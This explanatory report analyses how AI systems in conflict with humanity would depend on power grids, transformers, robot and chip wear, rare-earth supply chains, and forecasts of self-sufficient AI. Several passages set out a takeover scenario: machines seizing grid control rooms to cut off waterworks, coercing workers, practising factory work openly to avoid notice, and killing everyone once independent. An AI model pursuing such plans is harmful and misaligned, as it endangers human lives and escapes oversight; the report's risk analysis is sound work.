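In its attacks on Ukraine's power grid, Russia has concentrated on substations, using knowledge of the grid that dates from Soviet times. An AI system that had worked for a power company might know the layout just as well. The most expensive equipment in a substation is its large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it near customers. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build many of them to order.

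Buyers used to wait 7 to 14 months for a power transformer. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, says the wait is now well over 24 months in most major markets and close to 36 to 48 months for some specialised units. A survey of the US market in the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* puts the wait for large units at up to four years, twice as long as in 2021, and analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) gave the same upper figure in May 2026.

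Buyers spend much of that time waiting in a queue. A government at war could take over the orders of less urgent customers and get a transformer in months, but it couldn't quickly increase production. pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) quotes an executive at Hitachi Energy, a large manufacturer, who says the machines for a transformer factory take two to four years to obtain. Special steel and trained engineers are also scarce. If an attack destroyed several hundred large transformers, the survivors on either side would depend on spares and whatever they could move from elsewhere. The IEA advises countries to standardise and stockpile such equipment before a crisis.

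### How long power would last with no staff

In online debates about whether AI could outlive humanity, some people argue that the grid would collapse within days of losing its staff, shutting down the data centres. Others reply that solar panels need no operators, and that hydroelectric and nuclear stations might run by themselves for weeks or months.

The prediction that a large grid would last days without people is probably right. Automatic controls correct small imbalances, but people still decide which plants to start and how to respond to faults. The Iberian blackout shows how much can depend on them. Spain's operators manually switched devices called shunt reactors to bring down high voltage. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. A grid with nobody in the control room could fail at the first such disturbance.

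Fuel would also start to run out. Coal plants typically keep less than a day or two of coal in the bunkers that feed the boilers, and workers refill the bunkers from a stockpile outside. Gas plants could run only while pipelines held pressure. As plants stopped, automatic systems would disconnect customers to bring demand back in line with supply, which might keep parts of the grid running a little longer.

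Nuclear plants have fuel for a year or two, but they need a working grid to take their power. On 7 February 2026 the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine said that damage to high-voltage substations had forced nuclear plants to reduce their output. A reactor that loses its grid connection normally shuts down, and it then needs power to cool the fuel. The Zaporizhzhia plant, whose six reactors were already shut down, relied on diesel generators for this cooling for a month in autumn 2025. Some newer designs can cool themselves for 72 hours without operators or outside power, but only after they have stopped generating. No commercial nuclear plant has a record of producing power for weeks with nobody in charge, so any claim that one could do so for months is speculation.

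Hydroelectric stations are a better candidate for running without people. Many already have no staff on site and are operated from a distant control room. With a full reservoir and a steady local load, one might run for weeks or months before debris blocked its water intake or a fault shut it down. Someone would then have to find the cause and restart it. A station that lost most of its customers at once would probably disconnect within seconds.

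Solar panels can last for 25 to 30 years, though the inverters that turn their output into usable current often fail after 10 to 15. Most rooftop systems also switch off when the grid fails, to protect line workers, so someone would have to rewire them and add batteries. That is easy enough for one computer, but a 100 MW data centre would need roughly 500 MW of panels, because panels average about a fifth of their rated output even in a good location. The panels would cover about 10 square kilometres, and the site would need some 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour night.

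Both sides in the debate are therefore partly right. A continental grid would soon fail without operators, while a dam or a field of solar panels that supplied one nearby site could last much longer. Whether a small group of machines could rebuild from scavenged panels and chips is a separate question.

AI systems might be able to operate a grid without people, though. Much control-room work already happens on computers, and the Iberian investigation led to calls to automate manual switching, which would make a grid easier for AI systems to run. Repair workers are harder to replace. Ukraine needed thousands of them to climb pylons, move heavy parts and splice cables, and the machine side would need robots that could do the same under attack.

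### Who gets the last 100 megawatts

Suppose a damaged grid has 100 MW to spare, enough for one large data centre. Over a day that is 2.4 million kWh. If treating and pumping water takes 0.5 to 1 kWh per cubic metre, and each person gets 100 litres a day, then each person's water takes 0.05 to 0.1 kWh a day:

2,400,000 ÷ 0.1 = 24 million people

2,400,000 ÷ 0.05 = 48 million people.

The assumed energy use is realistic and perhaps slightly high. American waterworks use about 0.4 kWh per cubic metre for water from rivers and lakes and about 0.55 for water from wells. Treating the sewage takes another 0.3 to 0.6, for a total of around 1. Removing salt from seawater takes 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre, so in places that rely on it the same power would supply only 6 to 8 million people. At Sphere's minimum of 15 litres per person a day, the same power could in principle supply 160 to 320 million,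 but leaky city pipes don't work well at a fraction of their normal flow, and the pumps would be spread over a whole country.

The data centre could run about 70,000 H100 chips on that power, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the server and cooling. At Epoch AI's ratio, that is about a million digital workers, with the same very wide uncertainty as before. A side that controlled the electricity supply could therefore choose whether to power a large workforce of AI systems or the water supply of a medium-sized country.

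Grid operators can disconnect a district or a large customer at a substation and leave others connected. Ukraine does this every day with hourly outage schedules. If people held the control rooms, they could cut off hostile data centres and keep the waterworks running. If the machines held them, they could cut off the waterworks and keep the data centres running, without damaging anything they needed. Destroying the shared transformers would cut off both sides. Data centres would have one to three days of diesel, and the imaginary city described earlier had four days of stored water, so neither side would last long. An attacker would do better to secure a separate supply before destroying the transformers.

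A side that controls electricity can also use it to bargain. In early 2026 Hungary and Slovakia, which together supplied about two thirds of Ukraine's imported power, threatened to stop exporting it unless Russian oil began flowing through Ukraine again. According to OSW, neither country restricted its exports. Ukraine could have replaced some of that power from other neighbours. A data centre with gas turbines on site, as some already have, would be harder to threaten in this way, though it would still need gas.

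## How robots and computers wear out and what replacing them takes

Robots and computers wear out even when they have enough electricity. Robots would probably need replacement parts sooner than computers. A robot hand that does heavy warehouse work may last only a month or two, while most AI chips seem to keep working for years. A few companies make the replacement chips, and replacement magnets and batteries come mainly from China.

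### What breaks in a robot

A humanoid robot moves with dozens of electric motors, most of which turn a joint through a gearbox. Sensors measure the joint's position and the force on it. The battery limits how long the robot can work on one charge. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* gives 90 minutes to five hours in 2026, and GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands* gives two to four hours for two well-known models.

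Some makers are trying to get around this limit. The Galbot S1 changes its own battery and ran for up to eight hours on a charge in laboratory tests at an average of 60% speed (TechRepublic, *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*). Agility Robotics wants its Digit v5 to work more than 20 hours a day through rapid charging (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*).

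Frequent charging wears out a robot's battery. Lithium-ion cells typically lose about a fifth of their capacity after 1,000 to 2,000 full charges. A robot that ran for four hours per charge and worked 20 hours a day would use five charges a day and reach that point in 200 to 400 days. It would still run after that, but for less time on each charge.

Robot hands can fail much sooner. Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026), a Chinese business report on short-lived robot parts, quotes a development manager at the warehouse-robot company Geek+. The manager said that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day and that hands from the leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, which is one to two months of work. Another company told Yicai that some of its hands, made by Inspire Robots, broke after about 50 lifts of a 5-kilogram load. Inspire called this an outlier and said its hands had survived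 up to a million cycles under load in tests. Simple two-finger grippers last much longer, but they can't pick up everything a warehouse holds.

Gearboxes and motors usually last longer than a robot's hands. Many robot joints use a strain-wave gear, in which a thin steel cup flexes with every turn. Its bearing is often rated for around 10,000 hours, or about 500 days at 20 hours a day. Motors fail mainly when their bearings wear or their windings overheat. Cameras and force sensors are small and fairly cheap, but a robot with a badly calibrated sensor may drop things or fall over.

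The most detailed public account of how humanoid robots wear out in a factory is *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, by the manufacturer Figure AI. It describes an 11-month deployment in which the company's Figure 02 model ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. The forearm hardware failed most often, because motors, cables and electronics are packed into a small, hot space. Figure AI calls the failures "minimal" but gives no count. It retired the whole model after the deployment.

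Even 1,250 hours is only 52 days of continuous running. According to IIoT World, all the Digit robots at customers' sites have run for a combined total of over 65,000 hours, or about seven and a half robot-years. Nobody yet knows from experience what share of humanoids would survive five years of hard work. Industrial arms fixed to a factory floor have a far longer record and often last ten years or more with regular maintenance.

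### What breaks in a computing cluster

A machine in a data centre has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace separately, according to *HardwareDx* (2026), a paper on automated fault diagnosis. Most public figures on AI clusters concern the GPU (graphics processing unit), the processor that does most of the computation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training those models, became an early reference point because it lists the cause of each unexpected interruption.

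Meta used 16,384 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) caused 72. As a yearly rate, that is

16,384 × 54 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,424 GPU-years

(148 + 72) ÷ 2,424 ≈ 9% per GPU-year.

This figure counts interruptions, and a reset can clear some GPU faults, so the share of chips that needed replacing was probably lower. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant human intervention. But restarting a job on healthy machines does not repair the broken ones.

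Meta later reported a lower interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 0.105 interruptions per GPU-year from all causes, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3. Faults in GPU computation and HBM caused 30% of the interruptions, or about 3% per GPU-year, compared with the earlier 9%. The paper attributes the improvement to Meta's work on specific faults and its quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs.

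Other reported failure rates are much higher. Salpekar and colleagues also give one failure every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.29 failures per GPU per year, nearly three times their rate for the smaller job. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, or 24% to 60% a year, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Companies define a failure differently, which probably explains part of the spread.

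Researchers also disagree about which part of a GPU is weakest. In Meta's newer data, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) caused 23% of interruptions, more than anything else. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs in an Illinois supercomputer over 855 days and found memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, but most of those GPUs were older models. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites evidence that each H100 has memory errors about 3.2 times as often as its predecessor, the A100. Manufacturers seal HBM into the same package as the processor, so a technician can't swap it. The chip can replace a bad row of memory with a built-in spare, but once the spares run out, the whole unit may need replacing.

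Individual power supplies and cooling parts seldom cause trouble. Power supplies caused three of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 data, and cooling caused two of 678 in Meta's newer data. Servers usually carry duplicate power supplies and fans. A fault in the building is more serious because it can affect every machine in a room, and AI chips that lose their cooling shut down within minutes to prevent damage. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that facility and environmental faults made up 13% of repair tickets in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, while hardware accounted for 41% and software for 46%.

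Some faulty chips keep running but give wrong answers. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. An AI system on such a server could make mistakes without any sign that the hardware was at fault.

Operators keep spare machines running so that a failure causes little delay. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports holding four GPU servers in reserve for 60 in use and having hardware problems almost every week. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs need 5% to 20% extra capacity. Software can also warn of some faults. The ByteDance system typically did so 17 to 36 hours ahead, but it caught only 33% to 80% of faults, depending on the type.

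### How long chips last

Heavily used AI chips probably last longer than the three-year maximum often claimed. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that claim to a remark by an anonymous Google engineer, apparently in a paid interview. In the best-cooled section of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival in that section was above 90% in the coolest positions and just over 60% in the warmest, an average loss of roughly 2% to 8% a year. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server built with Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020.

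AI Impacts gives a GPU lifetime of five to seven years, which fits this evidence if it means the time before many chips fail or are no longer worth running. Companies often scrap working GPUs because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If the machine side lost its chip supply, it would have good reason to keep using the old ones.

Computers might also last longer if nobody touched them. Microsoft left ordinary servers in a sealed, nitrogen-filled underwater capsule for two years. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). One explanation is that no technician was there to knock a cable loose. But nobody could repair the failed servers either, and according to the paper, losses could build up over a longer period. AI servers also give off far more heat than ordinary ones.

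### How fast a fleet shrinks without replacements

Suppose a fleet has N₀ working robots and a fraction λ of those still working fails each year. Without replacements, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀·e^(−λt).

A stock of S spare robots can keep the fleet at full strength for

T = S/(λN₀) years.

This is the endurance time formula again, with λN₀ as the rate of use. For a million robots, a failure rate of 30% a year and 300,000 spares,

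T = 300,000 ÷ (0.3 × 1,000,000) = 1 year.

After that, the fleet halves about every 2.3 years (0.693 ÷ 0.3). About 500,000 robots would still be working 3.3 years after the supply stopped, and 250,000 after 5.6 years. Doubling the spares would add only one more year at full strength, while halving the failure rate would double both the original year at full strength and the halving time.

If factories still made P robots a year, the fleet would shrink or grow until it levelled off at P/λ, where λ is the annual failure rate. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. That pace, equal to 66,000 a year, could sustain a fleet of 220,000 at a 30% failure rate. Sustaining a million would take about four and a half times that production. Shipments had more than quadrupled in a year, though, so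 production could reach that level quickly.

The same formula works for computers. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) reports 31,881 failures among 504,624 hard drives at the storage company Backblaze over about 2.0 million drive-years, or 1.6% a year.

| Equipment | Failures per year | Time to lose half at a constant rate |
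|---|---|---|
| Robots in the example (assumed) | 30% | 2.3 years |
| Hardware in IBM's AI clusters | 24–60% | 1.2–2.9 years |
| GPUs and their memory, Llama 3 | 9% | 7.6 years |
| GPUs and their memory, Meta's newer data | 3% | about 22 years |
| Titan GPUs in the best-cooled section | 2–8% | about 8–39 years |
| Backblaze hard drives | 1.6% | about 43 years |

The IBM and Meta times are too short if repairs or resets return many failed machines to service. The longest times in the table are too long, because they are based on the assumption that old equipment fails no more often than new.

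### What a constant failure rate leaves out

Real failure rates change with age. Amer and Long found that drives failed more often when new or old than in middle age. Only 2% of the recorded running time came from drives more than eight years old, so a half-life of 43 years is extrapolated far beyond the data. Statistical models that agreed closely over three years differed by up to 18 percentage points on a drive's chance of surviving 15 years.

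Failure rates also vary by year and by design. Amer and Long's forecast ranges should have contained 95% of annual failure counts, but they contained only 44% when year-to-year swings were left out and 92% when they were included. Differences between drive models mattered more than the exact shape of the ageing curve. A machine side that built a million robots to one design could easily share parts among them, but one weak component could affect them all. If the failure rate doubled to 60% in a bad year, the 300,000 spares would last six months.

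Fighting would add to the losses from wear. If people destroyed robots at a rate of 30% a year, on top of the 30% lost to wear, the total rate would be 60%, and the fleet would halve every 1.2 years after its spares ran out. Resting some robots would slow the wear but leave fewer at work.

A single rate for a whole robot can also hide which part runs out first. If each of the million robots wears out one hand every one to two months, as the warehouse figures suggest, the fleet would need about 6 to 12 million hands a year. Inspire Robots, one of the leading makers, shipped just over 10,000 in 2025. The 300,000 spare robots have 600,000 hands, enough for about three to five weeks. The supply of hands would then limit the fleet, although the machine side could ease the shortage by fitting simpler grippers or giving the robots lighter work.

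### Where new chips come from

Advanced chips are the hardest parts to replace because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chip-making revenue in 2025 and makes most of the leading AI processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It ships a few dozen a year, and customers usually order them a year or more ahead.

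A silicon wafer typically spends about three months in the factory and goes through more than a thousand steps. Packaging and testing add several weeks, so finished chips would keep arriving for a few months after TSMC started its last wafer. A new factory usually takes two to four years to build, even with experienced engineers, and the machine side would also need to replace those engineers' skills.

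The chain depends on some obscure materials, such as the very pure quartz in the crucibles that wafer-makers use to melt silicon. These crucibles wear out quickly. Two companies mine most of the world's best quartz near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, with estimates of their share ranging from about 70% to 90%. Hurricane Helene stopped both in September 2024. The larger one restarted after about two weeks, and stocks held by crucible-makers and wafer-makers kept the industry supplied. A year-long stoppage could have done far more damage.

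Losing the chip factories would stop the machine side's growth long before it ended its computing. Even if chips failed at 60% a year and nobody repaired any of them, the five leading developers' 6.1 million H100 equivalents would take more than four years to fall to the 480,000 behind Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers:

ln(6,100,000 ÷ 480,000) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 4.2 years.

This assumes that the machine side held all those chips and lost none to attack. If it started with a tenth of them, it would have little room for losses.

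### Magnets and China's rare-earth controls

Most robot joints use motors with neodymium magnets, which are very strong for their weight. Neodymium is one of 17 metals called rare earths. Small amounts of two others, dysprosium and terbium, help the magnets stay magnetic when hot. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and makes a similar share of the magnets.

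Robots need only small quantities of magnets. Estimates range from about 1 to 4 kilograms per humanoid, so 300,000 replacement robots a year would use 300 to 1,200 tonnes, out of world production of more than 200,000 tonnes. A side that held even one large magnet plant and its raw materials could probably supply its robots. If it had neither, it would soon have to stop making motors that use these magnets.

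China's export controls tested how soon a shortage of rare-earth magnets would affect factories. In April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets that contain them. Official review could take up to 45 working days. By May, China's magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan on 26 May, about seven weeks after the controls began. Elon Musk said the controls had also affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Exports recovered over the summer as China approved more licences.

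The first factories therefore ran short after one to two months. A complete cut-off would have affected them sooner. If they were still receiving a quarter of their normal supply, a stock that lasted seven weeks would have lasted about five without deliveries. The shortage stopped some car production, but cars already on the road kept running, as existing robots would.

China announced much wider controls in October 2025, adding five more rare earths and covering some products that foreign companies made with Chinese material. It paused these controls for a year after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift reports that the April 2025 licences remain in force.

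China has also used this leverage over chip materials. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has suspended its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027. China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users still stands.

These controls are an imperfect analogy for a war with AI, because China wanted concessions and kept issuing some licences. In a war, whoever held the refineries might sell nothing to the other side, or an attack might destroy the refineries.

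### Batteries

China makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells and processes most of the graphite and other materials that go into them. Buyers can often get standard cells within weeks, but a new cell factory takes two or three years to build. Cells slowly lose capacity even in storage, which limits stockpiling. Robots have begun to help make batteries. TechRepublic reports that CATL, the largest battery-maker, says the Galbot S1 robot handles and picks materials on its production lines.

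Batteries are much easier to scavenge than chips. A humanoid might carry 2 kilowatt-hours, while an electric car often carries about 60, enough for 30 robots. Replacing the packs in a million robots once a year would take the cells from about 33,000 cars annually. The world has more than 50 million electric cars, although many are plug-in hybrids with smaller batteries. Someone would have to open the car packs safely, test the cells and assemble them into packs that fit the robots.

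### Which shortages stop machines at once

The table shows rough times for a machine side that loses one supply at a time and has only ordinary commercial stocks.

| Supply lost | Machines already working | New production |
|---|---|---|
| Power or cooling | Computers stop within minutes, or when backup fuel runs out; robots stop within hours | Stops almost at once |
| Robot hands | Heavily used robots drop out over one to two months | Continues, but new robots have no hands |
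| Batteries | Running time falls noticeably after about a year | Robot production stops when stocks run out, probably within weeks or months |
| Rare-earth magnets | Keep working until their motors fail | Motor production stops in one to two months |
| Advanced chips | Computing power shrinks over several years | Growth stops after a few months |
| Chip-making machines | No effect at first | Existing factories continue while their own spare parts last |

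Attacking the machine side's power and cooling would weaken it faster than attacking its mines or chip factories. Attacks on the factories would matter more in a war that lasted years.

### Substitutes, recycling and stripped parts

Designers can make motors without rare earths. Ferrite magnets contain mostly iron oxide but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, and induction motors need no permanent magnets. Motors of either kind are usually bigger or heavier for the same force. The extra size or weight matters little in a pump or a fixed factory arm, but much more in a robot's finger.

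Recyclers recover very little of the world's rare earths, because the magnets that contain them are small, brittle and often glued inside other products. If the machine side needed motors quickly, it could salvage whole ones instead. Electric cars, washing machines, drones and power tools contain large numbers of motors, but few would fit a robot's joint without a new gearbox and mounting.

Chips have no good substitute for the most demanding work, but the machine side could use less capable chips. The GPUs in gaming computers can run smaller AI models. Operators could also run chips more slowly and keep them cooler, which generally makes them last longer. *Oobleck* (2025) proposes chips that keep working at reduced speed after a fault. In its model of a data centre, operators who kept chips that had lost half their performance bought 50% fewer replacements. Today's AI chips mostly lack this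 ability, so the machine side would need new designs and a factory to make them.

Stripping broken machines for parts works best when failures are spread across many parts. Suppose a robot has ten main components that each fail equally often, and robots can swap them easily. One spare robot could then repair ten others, and the 300,000 spares in the example could last ten years instead of one. If nearly all failures were in one component, each spare could repair only one other robot, or two if the part came in pairs. With a part like Figure 02's troublesome forearm, a growing number of otherwise usable robots would be out of service once the good forearms ran out.

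## Whether machines could keep going without people

Machines with enough spare parts and salvage could run for years after losing their factories, but their numbers would still shrink. To last indefinitely, they would have to do every job in their own supply chain, including the many that people do now. Forecasts of when AI might be able to do this range from within five years to never.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

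In a January 2026 blog post, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone because people define "artificial general intelligence" in conflicting ways. To meet her definition, AI systems would have to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would need robots to repair power stations, power lines and data centres. Making more copies of themselves might be easy at first, because they could improve their software to fit more copies on the same chips. After that they would need new hardware, so they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and power stations to run the finished chips. Over longer periods they would also have to replace raw materials that ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry,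 and protect their equipment from geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids.

AI systems could know how to do all this and still fail to keep going. If people still maintained the power stations when everyone died, the systems might not get robots there in time to keep the power on. Cotra expects this to cause little delay, because she thinks companies will automate the AI supply chain within a couple of years of being able to.

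The definition is demanding because it requires growth, while machines at war with people may only need to outlast them. It also treats self-sufficiency as all or nothing. A later post on Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, measures it by degrees, based on how much an industry's output would fall if people stopped working. Farm output would still fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. Cotra calls the point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves "adequacy". At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

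AI systems could reach adequacy in chip-making and still die out if they made chips more slowly than the old ones failed. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats dependence on people as declining in stages, as machines make more of what they use. The share of output that machines could produce alone, called independence (θ) in one model of bargaining, could rise for years before it reached 1.

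### Why killing everyone could be suicide

AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably destroy itself. Its post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who warned in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems depend on electricity, spare parts and chips that people supply.
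2. Killing everyone would cut off those supplies.
3. An AI system with long-term goals needs to survive in order to pursue them.
4. Such a system would therefore not kill everyone until it was confident that it could replace them.

Machines depend on people today. In a 2023 Understanding AI article, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, Timothy B. Lee argued that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, along with any AI that relied on it.

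AI Impacts says that a clever enough AI might learn to do the work itself, but that the AI could not be confident of succeeding without trying. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but most people have such hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.

An AI could try to practise running chip factories and power grids before a conflict. AI Impacts thinks people would probably notice, because this is much harder to hide than a bad intention. This answer seems weaker than the others, because a chip company that wanted to cut costs might put AI in charge of a factory, and the AI would then practise openly with the owner's approval. An AI would have less to hide as more companies automated for commercial reasons.

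An AI might also force or persuade skilled workers to keep the supply chain running. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need nearly all the relevant people, who are spread around the world, and that winning them over would be much harder than winning over a small group it had chosen. Lee adds in a 2023 essay that an AI has no friends or family and can't meet anyone in person, so it would struggle to find people who would keep a secret for months or years. That is a good reason to doubt a secret plot, but it matters less once the conflict is open and the machine side has robots and weapons it could use to threaten workers directly.

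Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts that the argument would not apply to a system without long-term goals, but says such a system would also have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. But some people commit murder-suicide, and AI Impacts does not rule out an AI doing the equivalent.

An AI that needs people to keep it running has a reason to delay extinction, but not to leave people in charge. Cotra points out that AI systems could control the world while still relying on people for important physical work. An AI could also overestimate its own skills, kill everyone and then fail to keep itself running. Researchers at RAND count the ability to operate without people among the things AI would need to cause extinction.

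### The forecasts

In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine Asterisk how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

In a January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had also put the chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026 at 2.5%. That would have required a burst of progress that produced AI far better than any human expert. The AI would then have had to run its whole supply chain with about 10,000 humanoid robots and whatever other machinery it could adapt. With less than four weeks of the year left, there is no sign of this.

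Some of the gap between the forecasts comes from Cotra's view that superintelligent AI might invent microscopic machines that copy themselves, instead of relying on ordinary robots. She finds it hard to give that a very low probability. The conflict considered here excludes such machines, so her forecast for robots and factories alone would presumably be lower, but she gives no separate figure.

### Robot bodies and robot brains

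Both debaters agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra mainly blames the software, while Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to hold something without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing.

One way to test whether a robot's body or its software is at fault is to have a person control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that surgical robots under human control can be gentler and more precise than human hands, and that one can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. This supports Cotra, since the hardware could do delicate work with a skilled operator. But a surgical robot is expensive, stays in one place and has technicians to maintain it. A general-purpose robot would need hands that were both delicate and durable,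 and hands doing heavy warehouse work now last only a month or two.

Lee's other main objection is the cost of keeping robots working. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He compares humanoids to Starship's pavement delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere when he saw them six years before the debate. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, which Lee attributes partly to repair work and thin profits. Self-driving cars also improved more slowly than people expected once the cars could handle 99% of situations.

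Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

### How fast robots could multiply

Once a humanoid with all the necessary abilities exists, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair. Cotra asks whether production that was doubling every year would keep doubling, as it has for solar panels and batteries.

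In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months, though from such a small base that the trend may not last. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gearboxes for robot joints, which could support about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used them. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

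At 5 to 10 million a year, making 100 million robots would take 10 to 20 years, which happens to match Lee's range. But many would wear out in the meantime. At the 30% annual failure rate used earlier, a fleet supplied with 10 million new robots a year would level off at

10 million ÷ 0.3 ≈ 33 million.

To keep 100 million robots working at that rate of production, manufacturers would have to cut the failure rate to 10%. Lee is right to treat repair as seriously as production. But 33 million robots could be plenty if Cotra is right that a reasonably sized AI population needs only millions of bodies. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects people to build the first sophisticated robots, perhaps with AI designing the machines and managing the workers.

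Production has grown quickly since Cotra made her forecast. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) cites a count of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. In August, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times 2025's output.

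Most new humanoid robots still do no useful work, although the share that do is rising. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that about 70% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. The other 30% went into real work, up from 16% in 2025. Each factory or warehouse robot Sellers describes does one task in one controlled area. Tesla says it will need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That would be about a million a year, twice what Denain and Rivière think today's gearbox supply could support.

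### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that AI systems could learn all the necessary skills from documents. Much of what skilled workers know is tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and may find hard to explain. In a chip factory, for example, they learn which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee therefore guesses that chip-making might take decades to restart without its present workers.

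The American nuclear weapons programme had a problem of this kind with Fogbank, a classified warhead material that it stopped making in 1989. When it decided in 2000 to make more, few records remained and most of the experienced staff had gone. It took about eight years to resume production. Engineers eventually found that the old process had relied on an impurity whose importance the original workers had not recognised. They recovered the process by experiment, but this was only one material. Machines could face many such problems at once, and might need to solve them before their existing chips failed.

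Cotra suggests two ways AI systems could acquire experts' tacit skills. Companies could train AI on these skills while the experts are still alive, because automating their work would be profitable. AI systems might also become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The training would have to happen before a conflict, while trial and error could happen afterwards but would use up time and materials.

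### Whether profit would finish the job

Lee is not sure that companies would gain much from removing the last workers. A chip factory without staff would save on salaries but might not make more chips. He assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and people fix what goes wrong.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that factories in the United States struggle to find trained staff. TSMC postponed the start of production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to outgrow TSMC's production, which would make any way of building more factories valuable. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that a lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle than a lack of labour.

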